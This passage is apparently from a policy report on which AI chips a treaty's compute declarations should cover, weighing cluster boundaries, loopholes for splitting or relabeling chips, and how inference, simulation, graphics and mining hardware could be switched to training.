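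| Boundary | Largest cluster (million TPP) | Chips in clusters above 253,184 TPP | Chips in clusters above 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 29.8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Network | 16.2 | 1,280 | 1,024 |
| Owner | 16.2 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Job | 16.2 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With the same size threshold, the operators would have to list twice as many chips under the building boundary as under the job boundary. The 16 MI300As in each simulation have a combined TPP of 251,040, just under the draft treaty's limit, so the job row excludes group C. If the operator gave each simulation 32 chips instead, the job row would include all 256.

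For an inventory, the building is the most practical of the four boundaries. An inspector can check it without asking about contracts or workloads, and the operator can't change it by unplugging a cable. But it needs a rule for neighboring buildings, since large AI data centers often consist of several halls on one campus.

### Splitting and pooling

An operator can avoid declaration by dividing its chips into smaller clusters. Suppose a rule defines a cluster by its network boundary and covers only clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. The operator of group A could disconnect the network cables and link the 128 servers in pairs, creating 64 clusters of exactly 16 H100s each, none of them declarable. Technicians could reconnect the servers in a few days.

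Under the building boundary, the operator would have to move the pairs to 64 different buildings, which is more trouble, but the chips could still train together using the low-communication methods described earlier. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, with a combined TPP of about 288,000, so every participant would have exceeded the draft treaty's limit. But seven B200s have a TPP of 252,000, just below the limit, and a pair of H100 servers has nearly nine tenths of a participant's arithmetic speed, so a group of compliant sites could probably manage a similar run. If 64 pairs lost no time to communication, they would reach 10^24 operations in 23 days, the same as group A.

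A rule can respond by adding up sites that work together, as the November 2026 rule does with "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the same list with "or" in place of "and". A company might have 512 H100s in each of two cities and send each user's request to the less busy site, without copying data between them. If one feature is enough, the sites are linked and their total of 16.2 million TPP is over the limit, but if all three are required, each site counts separately at 8.1 million.

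Both summaries include digital links as well as physical ones, so an operator can't avoid having its sites counted together by using the internet instead of a private cable. The definition also seems to fit low-communication training, since sites that train one model together share a workload and regularly exchange copies of its weights. But the authority has to find out that the sites are cooperating. Two companies that trained one model together from separate buildings would look like unrelated customers until someone examined their network traffic or contracts.

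Operators can respond by drawing their own cluster boundaries. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might add them together, and whether to separate out the computing that serves customers from the restricted countries. A company could follow this advice honestly and end up with two smaller clusters instead of one.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Katten describes it as applying to the computing provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same hall, each uses 7.9 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. A declaration threshold based on installed chips, regardless of customer, would avoid this question.

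### How many sites a small threshold would add

No one has published a count of the sites that have more than 16 H100-equivalents, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide allows a rough calculation. If 99 percent of them were in halls of 10,000 and the rest were in groups of 32 at universities, hospitals and small companies, there would be about 2,000 large halls and 6,300 small sites. A threshold of 759 H100s would cover only the large halls, and lowering it to 16 would roughly quadruple the number of sites covered and add 1 percent to the number of chips covered.

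One percent of the world's chips is still about 202,000, so the lower threshold may be more worthwhile than those numbers suggest. An evader who quietly bought 1,024 H100s from these sites would have as many as group A. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Small sites are unlikely to be used to train a large model, but if they don't have to declare their chips, an evader could buy some from them without leaving a record.

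A threshold that adds up TPP could also bring in sites that have nothing to do with AI. Forty-eight RTX 4090s have an aggregate TPP of 253,680, slightly more than 16 H100s. The US definition covers the RTX 4090 although it is marketed as a gaming card, so a gaming café with 48 computers that each contain one would be over the limit. A drafter could exclude consumer cards from the sum, but then an operator could fill a data hall with them and stay under the limit.

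The authority would not have to visit every small site. The earlier arithmetic for sampling chips also works for sites. If a widespread trade in undeclared chips left one small site in 20 missing some, 60 random visits would very probably reveal it. They would be much less likely to expose a single cheat, because the chance that they include one particular site out of 6,300 is about 1 percent.

Scher and colleagues would deal with small sites by having states consolidate AI chips in monitored facilities. Under their draft, no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere. A university laboratory with 32 H100s would have to send at least half of them to such a facility and use them over the internet. Inspectors would have far fewer places to visit, but the laboratory would pay for the move and for space in the facility. A hospital that trains models on patient records might also have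 to send those records off its premises.

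## Should chips that run trained models be declared?

If the authority exempted group B, which serves users on the same kind of chip that group A uses for training, the example hall's declaration would lose a quarter of its 2,048 chips and 27 percent of its aggregate TPP.

There is a reasonable case for exempting chips that run trained models. Serving users doesn't change a model's weights, so group B currently adds nothing to a training run that an agreement might cap. Counting inference would also bring in many operators who will never train a large model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, services that run openly published models, and systems that recommend videos or advertisements,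 among other uses.

Inspecting inference is also intrusive, because the evidence of what a chip did includes customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, and their draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models. But their register would still include clusters that only run existing models, and inspectors would determine which chips are running those models and which are training new ones.

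### How quickly group B could start training

To switch group B to training, the operator stops the program that serves users and starts a training program. Each server has to load the model's weights. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take about 6 seconds to transfer over a 200-gigabit-per-second connection. Reading the weights from storage is usually slower, but the whole change should take minutes if the training software is ready.

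Group B's slow network would then lengthen the training. Training the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example at 40 percent of peak speed, the group would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 93 days, compared with 57 if sharing gradients took no time. An authority that had exempted the group would have about three months to notice the training before it reached the limit.

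Some operators switch chips between running and training models every day. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it serves its models on all of its servers by day and moves some to research and training at night, when fewer people use the service. Over one 24-hour period, the service occupied 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and about 227 on average. If group B followed the same pattern, 18 percent of its chip-hours (one chip for one hour) would be free for other work. With the chips running at half their peak speed, that time would allow about 4 × 10^21 operations a day, so the operator could pass the draft treaty's 10^22 reporting threshold in two and a half days.

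A much larger site, Colossus 1, changed its use in 2026. The AI company xAI built the data center to develop its own models, then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), the site has roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Anthropic can use for both training and inference. Techopedia quotes Anthropic's Tom Brown as saying that Claude inference would ramp up there "in the next few days". This is a move toward inference. Drafters would worry more about a move toward training, which should not need new hardware at Colossus 1 because its network is already suited to training.

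### Chips sold for inference

An exemption could instead cover only chips that are poor at training. Training needs more memory than inference because the chips must also store a gradient for every weight and, with the usual methods, two running averages that set the size of each weight's update. At 16 bits per number, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 560 gigabytes during training, compared with 70 gigabytes for inference at 8 bits.

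Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of memory. About 300 of these chips could hold the model for inference, but training it would take more than 2,400, even without storing the intermediate results of each step. If an agreement capped only training, a drafter could exempt such chips at little risk.

Most chips sold for inference are more flexible. Amazon makes Inferentia2 for inference and its first Trainium chip for training, but the two have the same type of core, the same amount of memory and the same peak speed at 16 bits. They differ mainly in the speed of their links. The H20 is good at inference, but it can also train, at about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed.

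Even a chip that only runs models can help make new ones. When Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026, it said its researchers would use the chip for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data.

### Inference inside a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the operator changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle starts again. Writing the answers is inference, and on the hardware it looks much like serving users.

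Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If every generated token is used once for training, a quarter of the operations are inference. Inference's share of chip-hours can be much larger, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in ordinary training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, which they call inference-heavy. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent. Both reinforcement learning ranges are assumptions, not measurements.

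Suppose chips reach 5 percent of peak speed during inference, when they write answers, and 30 percent when changing the weights. The time per token is then proportional to 2 / 0.05 = 40 for inference and 6 / 0.30 = 20 for changing the weights, so inference uses two thirds of the chip-hours. If the hall's operator ran reinforcement learning on all 1,536 H100s, about 1,024 would be writing answers and 512 would be changing the weights.

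Group B would be well suited to writing the answers because its servers would need little from the rest of the hall except new weights after each update, which its slow network could deliver in seconds. If the rule exempted chips running inference, the operator could truthfully leave two thirds of a training run's chips off the list.

Scher and colleagues close part of this gap by defining a training run as any process that optimizes a model's weights, and they name reinforcement learning as an example. But their definition doesn't appear to cover synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. A model with 70 billion weights uses about 1.4 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, and training a 10-billion-weight model on that text takes another 6 × 10^22. The operator would have to report the training run and hand over the text, but the operations used to write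 the text, 70 percent of the total, would not count toward the limit.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers rarely publish how many chips they assign to each kind of work, so the best evidence is what they spend.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
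| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The half-year figures for Anthropic are the most reliable because they are based on its October 2026 IPO prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports the same total for compute and infrastructure, $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* partly estimates the split between R&D and serving, putting free access to Claude at up to $640 million. Adding that to paid use would raise the serving share to at most 34 percent.

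Epoch AI took Anthropic's full-year figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. It also collected the press reports that gave OpenAI's figure for serving customers. OpenAI's research figure is an estimate that Denain and Wu cite. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their own figures when they listed their shares in January 2026.

The "research and training" column contains a lot of inference. Anthropic's figure includes its employees' use of Claude, but the company doesn't disclose how much. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for much of the rest. A rule that listed only the chips working on a final training run would therefore have covered about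 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending that year.

These are shares of spending, not operations. They are probably close to shares of chip-hours, since cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. But experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, so experiments' share of operations is smaller than their share of spending.

The split can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, yet the share of compute used to serve customers fell. The company told investors that demand exceeded its supply of compute and that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". An inspector could not assume that chips serving customers in one quarter would still serve them in the next.

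Some inference doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 percent, or 50 percent at most. Its estimate for Anthropic is also 25 percent. If that still held in 2026, serving would take about 42 percent of the compute used for Claude, instead of 27 percent. The duty to declare should therefore fall on whoever operates the chips.

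### When the agreement limits deployment

Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference, controls must cover inference too. Their draft avoids that need by stopping training early. Baker and colleagues include inference from the start, as a use of compute that operators declare and a verifier checks. One of their example rules would halt large-scale deployment of a model while it poses an unmanageable security risk.

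It is also becoming harder to separate building a capable model from running one. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Scher and colleagues worry that their draft relies too heavily on the link between capability and large training runs. The stated purpose of BIS's November 2026 rule likewise makes no exception for inference.

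### Three ways to treat group B

The authority could exempt group B, list its chips with their use, or ask for chip-hours broken down by use. The table applies each option to the 1,536 H100s in groups A and B over a 90-day quarter.

| Treatment | What the operator declares | Records it has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt inference | 1,024 chips | Proof that the other 512 ran only inference |
| List the chips and state their use | 1,536 chips, with 512 marked as inference | Serial numbers and the date of each change of use |
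| Declare chip-hours by use | 3.3 million chip-hours, with 1.1 million for inference | Job logs, token counts, and samples of prompts and answers |

Exempting chips that run trained models seems to involve the least paperwork, but it requires the authority to check chips that are not on its list. Baker and colleagues mention avoiding this by locking chips into "fixed sets" too small to be practical for training, but the H100s in the hall have no such lock.

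Listing the chips with their use adds one column to an ordinary inventory, but the entry can go out of date quickly. In the 90 days between updates in Scher and colleagues' draft, group B could do about 2 × 10^24 operations at half of peak speed, twice the draft's limit. The draft requires 14 days' notice before an operator moves chips, but this doesn't cover a change of use. The operator should therefore have to report that too, at least when it lasts longer than a night.

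Chip-hours measure how much chip time each use received, which suits chips that change jobs daily. The operator must also account for all the chip-hours the inventory provides, including idle time. For 512 chips over 90 days, that is 1,105,920 chip-hours. Chip-hours from different chip models need weighting, because an L40S has about 37 percent of the TPP of an H100.

To check the hours claimed for serving users, Baker and colleagues propose comparing them with the work done:

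chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

If group B serves a model with 70 billion weights, each token takes about 140 billion operations. At 20 percent of peak speed, an H100 processes about 5.1 million tokens per hour, so the group should process 5.6 trillion tokens in the quarter. If the operator can show only 4.5 trillion, a fifth of the chip-hours are unexplained, which is enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations of training at half of peak speed. But an honest operator whose chips ran at 16 percent of peak speed would report the same numbers.

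Baker and colleagues note that utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. If the authority assumes a high figure, it will wrongly accuse inefficient operators, and if it assumes a low one, it will leave room for hidden training. An operator could also overstate how much inference it ran by claiming to have answered the same question many times, or by supplying answers that took less computing than it declared.

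Checking such claims requires keeping some prompts and answers, which may contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add around 0.01 percent to the cost of inference. To protect privacy, they suggest deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or storing a random sample that the verifier chooses.

The best treatment depends on the purpose of the declaration. Only a cap on training favors an exemption, and only for hardware such as Groq's chip or chips locked into small sets. For H100s, even a cap on training requires listing group B.

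The list with stated uses is the best way to track the world's stock of chips. Chip-hours would be a poor substitute because they leave out chips that are still in crates.

For a limit on deployment, declaring chip-hours would be more useful than listing chips. A list would show the same 512 inference chips whether they processed a million tokens or a trillion, and it would omit any hours in which group A served users. Chip-hour totals would still be too coarse to reveal a small violation. If the operator kept one eight-chip server running a model that had failed a safety test, that server would use about 0.5 percent of the two groups' chip-hours, far less than the uncertainty in their utilization.

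## Should chips used for simulation, graphics or cryptocurrency mining be declared?

Groups C to F of the example hall run physics simulations, render graphics and mine cryptocurrency. Their operator could argue that they don't belong in an AI declaration because they currently do no AI work, but a drafter also has to consider how easily each group could be switched to running AI models. Switching would be easy for the simulation chips in group C and impossible for the Bitcoin machines in group F.

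### Why simulations use long numbers

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how each one changes over many short time steps. Suppose the air pressure in a block is 1,013 hectopascals and rises by 0.1 in one step. Near 1,013, 16-bit numbers are 0.5 apart, so the computer would round the result back to 1,013 and lose the increase. 64-bit numbers are about a tenth of a trillionth apart there, so the computer would record it. Low precision does much less harm in a neural network.

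Chip makers no longer build separate chips for simulation and AI. The MI300A in group C, for example, is designed for both. Supercomputer centers want chips that are good at both, partly because low-precision arithmetic can speed up simulations too.

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A companion test lets them do most of the work with shorter numbers. The machine finds an approximate solution at low precision, then repeatedly calculates the remaining error at 64 bits and corrects for it until the answer is as accurate as an all-64-bit one. The table shows scores for four machines from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), in exaflops (quintillions of operations per second).

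| Machine | Main chip | 64-bit score | Mixed-precision score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 1.81 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 1.00 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| LineShine, China | LX2, a CPU | 2.20 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4, Japan | Nvidia B200 | 0.14 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

El Capitan's 11,340,000 cores come to 45,000 MI300A chips, since the ranking counts 252 cores per chip. Their combined peak at 16 bits is about 44 exaflops, and their total TPP is 706 million, equal to that of about 44,600 H100s. At half that peak, El Capitan would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 13 hours.

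JUPITER's GH200 chips combine a CPU with a GPU from the same generation as the H100. Slides from a December 2025 seminar at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, list JUPITER's speed as more than 40 exaflops at 8-bit precision, 40 times its 64-bit score (RIKEN, 2025).

An agreement that caps training should not exempt chips for being unusually fast at 64-bit operations relative to 16-bit ones. An MI300A does one 64-bit operation for every 16 at 16 bits, while an H100 does one for every 29. Exempting chips with ratios like the MI300A's would remove El Capitan, which uses MI300As and is the fastest machine in the mixed-precision ranking. The ratio measures how specialized a chip is for AI, but a cap on training has to be based on how much AI work the chip can do.

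LineShine is a harder case because it has no accelerators. Dividing its peak speed by its 45,360 processors gives about 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, or a TPP of about 3,860. A processor that packs four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number runs four times as fast, but its TPP stays the same. LineShine's ratio of 3.6 is close to four, so its processors probably score below the main US threshold of 4,800 in every format. Whether they fall in the lower band depends on their die area. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip is undocumented, including its factory and manufacturing process.

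Of the four machines, LineShine has the ratio least suited to AI, but it matches JUPITER's mixed-precision score because it is so large. A declaration based only on paragraph 3A090.a would probably leave LineShine out.

### What supercomputers have done with AI

Scientists have already used these machines for AI. Before El Capitan moved to secret work, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a protein model on it and on a smaller sister machine. According to the lab, they produced more than 41 million predicted protein structures, which serve as training data for a newer model, OpenFold3. After the team and AMD's engineers tuned the software for the MI300A, it made predictions 17 times as fast as the original version. These runs were inference, but their output was used for training, like the synthetic text described earlier.

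Work on JUPITER has come closer to the draft treaty's ban. Researchers trained CytoNet, a model of the brain's cell structure, on 4,096 of its GH200s in less than five days, according to EBRAINS, a European research network for brain science. If the chips ran at half of their peak 16-bit speed for the full five days, they did about 9 × 10^23 operations, just below the level the draft would ban and far above its 10^22 threshold for monitoring. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe's AI Booster* describes JUPITER's 24,000 or so GPUs as a resource for intensive AI training, with a separate inference module to follow.

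On the Swiss system Alps, the simulation, weather and AI platforms share one high-speed network, with only logical boundaries between them, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). Staff can move a machine from one platform to another by changing a label in the management software and reconfiguring the machine. They did this during the training of the Apertus model, temporarily adding chips to the run to meet a release deadline.

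The computer that trained the largest Apertus model is also used for weather forecasting. The training run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. At 30 percent of peak 16-bit speed, that is about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft treaty's limit.

The change did take a lot of engineering. On up to 4,096 GPUs, faults appeared that involved the drivers, operating system, network and storage together. The center had to move 63 terabytes of training text to faster flash storage. Its engineers also wrote new low-level code for one of the model's functions because the original would not run with some software versions. An operator that has already solved these problems could start the next run much sooner.

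Older supercomputer designs can also train large models, though less efficiently. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a benchmark of a 320-billion-weight model on 32,768 GPU dies inside AMD MI250X accelerators, the type used in the US supercomputer Frontier. The software achieved 22 percent of the hardware's peak, or about 1.4 exaflops. At that speed, a run would reach 10^24 operations in just over eight days.

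### The secrecy of weapons simulation

El Capitan is mainly used to model the performance and safety of nuclear weapons. It also supports warhead certification, nonproliferation and counterterrorism, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). *El Capitan System Readiness* (Bertsch and LeGendre, July 2025) summarizes the work of preparing the machine for the laboratory's classified computing environment.

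A list of El Capitan's chips would reveal very little, because the TOP500 already publishes the chip model, number of cores, power draw and name of the laboratory. The software, the warhead data and the record of who ran what are secret. The laboratory has three warhead programs under way, and a rival could use a log of chip-hours by project to work out which was getting the most attention. The chip-hours declaration suggested for inference would therefore reveal much more here than an inventory would.

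A state might ask to leave its weapons computers off the list, citing nuclear safeguards, which can exempt material for non-nuclear use. But some of these computers run commercial AI models. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), another US weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 GH200s and serves researchers from all three US weapons laboratories, who use it to study aging plutonium, among other things. Its aggregate TPP is about 40 million, more than three times the limit in the November 2026 export rule. An exemption for weapons computers would cover Venado, and inspectors could not enter to see how much of its time went to AI.

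States might accept a narrower concession more readily. The laboratory would declare the number and model of its chips, as everyone else does, but would not have to disclose what they run. Other states would then at least know how much training the site could do.

### What a simulation exemption would cost

Supercomputers hold a small share of the world's AI compute. The 500 machines on the November 2026 Top500 list total 19.57 exaflops at 64 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan reaches 1.81 exaflops with chips equivalent to 44,600 H100s, and at the same ratio the whole list would equal about 480,000. The estimate is rough because some machines have no accelerators and others, like CHIE-4, have far more AI speed for the same 64-bit score. The 480,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 percent of the 15.8 million in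 the largest known AI data centers, an Epoch AI figure cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

The 3 percent left out would include El Capitan, which alone could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in less than a day. An exemption would also give operators a reason to describe new AI clusters as scientific computers. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in the June ranking, consists of H100s in the company's Azure cloud, and its hardware would not prevent Microsoft from calling it a simulation machine.

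Listing supercomputers would add little work. Of the 500 ranked machines, 291 have accelerators, so even a complete list would add only a few hundred sites to the thousands that a low threshold already covers. The slowest ranked machine scores 2.857 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) at 64 bits. Reaching that score would take about 70 MI300A chips, over four times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller university clusters would add more entries, but a size threshold can handle those without referring to simulation.

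### Graphics cards and the neural networks inside them

A graphics chip calculates which surfaces are visible and how light falls on them, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming chips have also had tensor cores, which speed up neural networks. Tracing enough rays of light for a clean image is slow, so the chip traces only a few and a small neural network removes the resulting speckles. Other networks convert low-resolution frames into sharper ones. A card rendering a film may therefore already be running a neural network, and anyone drafting an exemption for graphics would have to decide whether that counts as AI.

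Film studios render on groups of machines called render farms. A 90-minute film has 129,600 frames. If each frame takes one card an hour, the 256 L40S cards in group D would finish the film in about 21 days. Each frame can be rendered separately, so the cards hardly need to communicate and a slow network is good enough. When the film is done, the cards are free until the next project.

Cloud gaming companies run games in data centers and stream the video to players. They need the most graphics cards in the evening and could use the spare ones to serve an AI model in the morning, much as DeepSeek moves its idle inference servers to research at night.

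The L40S can run AI models without new hardware, though its memory is slow for an AI chip. At half of peak speed, group D could in theory complete a training run of 10^22 operations in about two and a half days. A run of 10^24 would take about eight months, or longer if one large model had to be split across the cards, because they lack fast links to each other.

Workstation cards are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, which designers and engineers use at their desks, has the same 568 tensor cores and 48 gigabytes of memory as the L40S, with a TPP of about 5,800. An architecture firm with 44 of them in one office would exceed the draft treaty's 16-H100 limit, even if no one there had ever trained a model. Listing the cards would burden such firms, which would have to keep a register or send some cards to a monitored facility. A higher size threshold would spare them. An exemption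 for graphics would too, but it would also exempt a data hall full of L40S cards.

### Gaming cards in AI work

Researchers have used gaming cards for AI since before anyone sold AI chips. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the image model that set off the current boom in neural networks, on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards.

bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that Nvidia once kept data-center customers away from its consumer GeForce cards by artificially limiting their 64-bit speed. The limit made no difference to games but made the cards unsuitable for much scientific work. When customers moved to work that didn't need 64-bit numbers, they began to fill data centers with the cheaper GeForce cards. The limit still exists, and it still doesn't slow lower-precision work. An H100 is about 60 times as fast as an RTX 3090 at 64 bits,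 but only about seven times as fast at 8 bits.

Nvidia could not easily limit short-number arithmetic in the same way, because games now use it too. This is also why a data-center card and a gaming card can share one chip design, as the L40S and the RTX 4090 do, and differ mainly in memory and cooling. Workshops in China have removed even those differences by moving the RTX 4090's chip to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, and adding a server-style cooler. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai rent out unmodified RTX 3090s and 4090s by the hour for AI work.

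### Machines that can only mine Bitcoin

A Bitcoin miner combines a summary of recent transactions with a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a 256-bit output. If the output is below a target, the miner earns new coins. Otherwise it tries another number. The chips in group F repeat this calculation trillions of times per second. They can't be programmed to do a different one, and they have no memory for a model's weights.

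Listing group F would therefore add 1,000 machines to the declaration but no AI compute. The group still matters to an authority because its machines draw about 3 megawatts, enough to power roughly 2,100 H100s and their cooling. Those H100s would have an aggregate TPP of 33 million, more than the total declared for the hall under the US definition.

Mining companies have been making this exchange on a large scale, as in Core Scientific's refit for CoreWeave. In November 2025 IREN, an Australian company that started in Bitcoin mining, signed a $9.7 billion contract to provide Microsoft with Nvidia GB300 chips at a site in Texas. In both cases the companies kept using the land and power connection and replaced the miners with new machines. An authority would get little warning of this from a list of Bitcoin machines, but it would learn of the change if companies had to report new accelerators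 when they arrive.

### Graphics cards that mine

The designers of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, wanted people to be able to mine it on ordinary graphics cards. For each hash, a miner had to read 64 random 128-byte pieces of data from a table of several gigabytes, so memory speed limited the mining rate. An RTX 3090 can read 936 gigabytes per second, enough for about 114 million hashes. Fast memory also helps a card generate text, so miners were buying the fast memory that AI inference also needs.

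Most Ethereum miners used high-end GPUs, though specialized machines existed. DSHR's Blog (2022) mentions only a few of the E9 machines that the Chinese company Bitmain launched in July 2022. Ethereum ended mining on September 15, 2022, in a change known as the Merge. It switched to "proof of stake", in which people who deposit coins approve new transactions in place of miners (Tom's Hardware, *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free*, 2022).

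Some miners sold their cards before the Merge, which helped to halve the price of many models during 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022). Others kept mining until the Merge, and some then moved to smaller currencies that still use GPUs, as group E's operator must have done. DSHR's Blog estimates that the Merge cut cryptocurrency's carbon emissions by only about 35 percent, because most of the electricity went to Bitcoin mining, where GPUs can't compete.

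If an agreement had exempted mining GPUs from declaration in 2022, the authority would have had no record of them when Ethereum stopped using mining that September. It would not have known how many went to gamers and how many to people who wanted cheap AI hardware.

The thousand RTX 3090s in group E would need some work before they could run AI well. Miners often attach many cards to one cheap computer, each over a single PCIe lane that carries about 1 gigabyte per second, because mining moves almost no data. Loading a 20-gigabyte model over that link takes about 20 seconds, and then each card could serve a user on its own at about 47 tokens per second. With one user per card, the whole group could generate 47,000 tokens per second, compared with 86,000 for group B's 512 H100s. Group B's lead would grow with larger batches, because its chips have more memory left for conversations. Even so,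 group E could support a sizable service, which matters if an agreement limits deployment.

The cards are less suited to training. Each RTX 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of at most 3 billion weights at 8 bytes per weight. A larger model would have to be split across cards connected by the slow links. The operator could move the cards into proper servers with a faster network, but renting newer chips would probably be cheaper.

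### Nvidia's license for gaming cards

Around the start of 2018, Nvidia added a clause to the license for its GeForce driver software that banned data-center use except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The Register (2018) pointed out that this ruled out machine learning, simulation and analytics on GeForce cards in data centers. Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centers, but Data Center Dynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy the similar, more expensive Tesla cards.

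NVIDIA's license still contained the clause in July 2026, including the words "except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". The license also forbids customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting services. Under these terms, the operator of the example hall may mine with group E but may not use it to serve a model. If the operator serves a model anyway, it loses the license and must destroy its copies of the software.

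The owner's promise not to use the cards for AI in a data center is a weak basis for exempting them in a treaty. The license covers the driver, not the card, and doesn't define "datacenter". An operator willing to break an international agreement is also unlikely to comply with a driver license. Only Nvidia can enforce it, and Nvidia's interest is in selling its more expensive cards. In 2021 Nvidia also added a limiter to some gaming cards to slow Ethereum mining, but miners found ways around it.

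### Which of the four groups could run AI

A chip can't do AI work if it can't multiply matrices at a useful speed or if no one can reprogram it. The other chips differ in how much an operator would have to change to make them run AI well. The last column of the table shows how long each group would take to do 10^24 operations at half its peak 16-bit speed, ignoring delays from slow links.

| Group | Ability to do AI work | What the operator would have to change | Time to 10^24 operations |
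|---|---|---|---|
| C, MI300A | Fully able | Software | 92 days |
| D, L40S | Fully able | Software, and the network for large training runs | 247 days |
| E, RTX 3090 | Able but poorly suited | Software, servers and network | 162 days |
| F, Bitcoin machine | Unable | The machines themselves | Never |

Group E's chips are less suitable than group D's, but on paper it would finish sooner because it has about four times as many. Poor suitability therefore supports setting a higher minimum number for declaring such cards, rather than exempting them regardless of number.

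The current use of groups C and D is not a good reason to exempt them under any of the three purposes. Group F can be exempt under all three. Group E should be declared if the agreement limits deployment or tracks the world's stock of chips. If the aim is only to cap training, leaving group E out would be defensible, though the operator could declare it with almost no effort, in one line giving the model and number of cards. With a minimum of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner would need 112 RTX 3090s before having to declare them, so the rule would not affect people who play games at home.

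## Can an outsider check what a declared chip is running?

The operator of the example hall could list group B as "inference" and group C as "physics simulation", and both entries might be true on the day of the declaration. But the H100s and MI300As in those groups can also train models, so the entries are of little use unless an authority can check them later. Looking at the machines doesn't help, because an H100 training a model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

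In 2026 researchers tested whether they could tell from outside what a chip was running, based on its electricity use or the readings it reports about itself. The laboratory results are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they hold in a working data center.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it could reveal about confidential work |
|---|---|---|
| Current in a chip's power cable | The inspector owns the probe, the operator runs the chip | The kind of work, and possibly the model's design |
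| Power use of the building | The inspector owns the meter, the operator controls everything behind it | Total load, and the rhythm of the largest jobs |
| Counters reported by the chip | The operator's software passes on the readings | How busy the chip is and how much memory a job fills |
| Logs of jobs | The operator writes them | Users, projects and running times |

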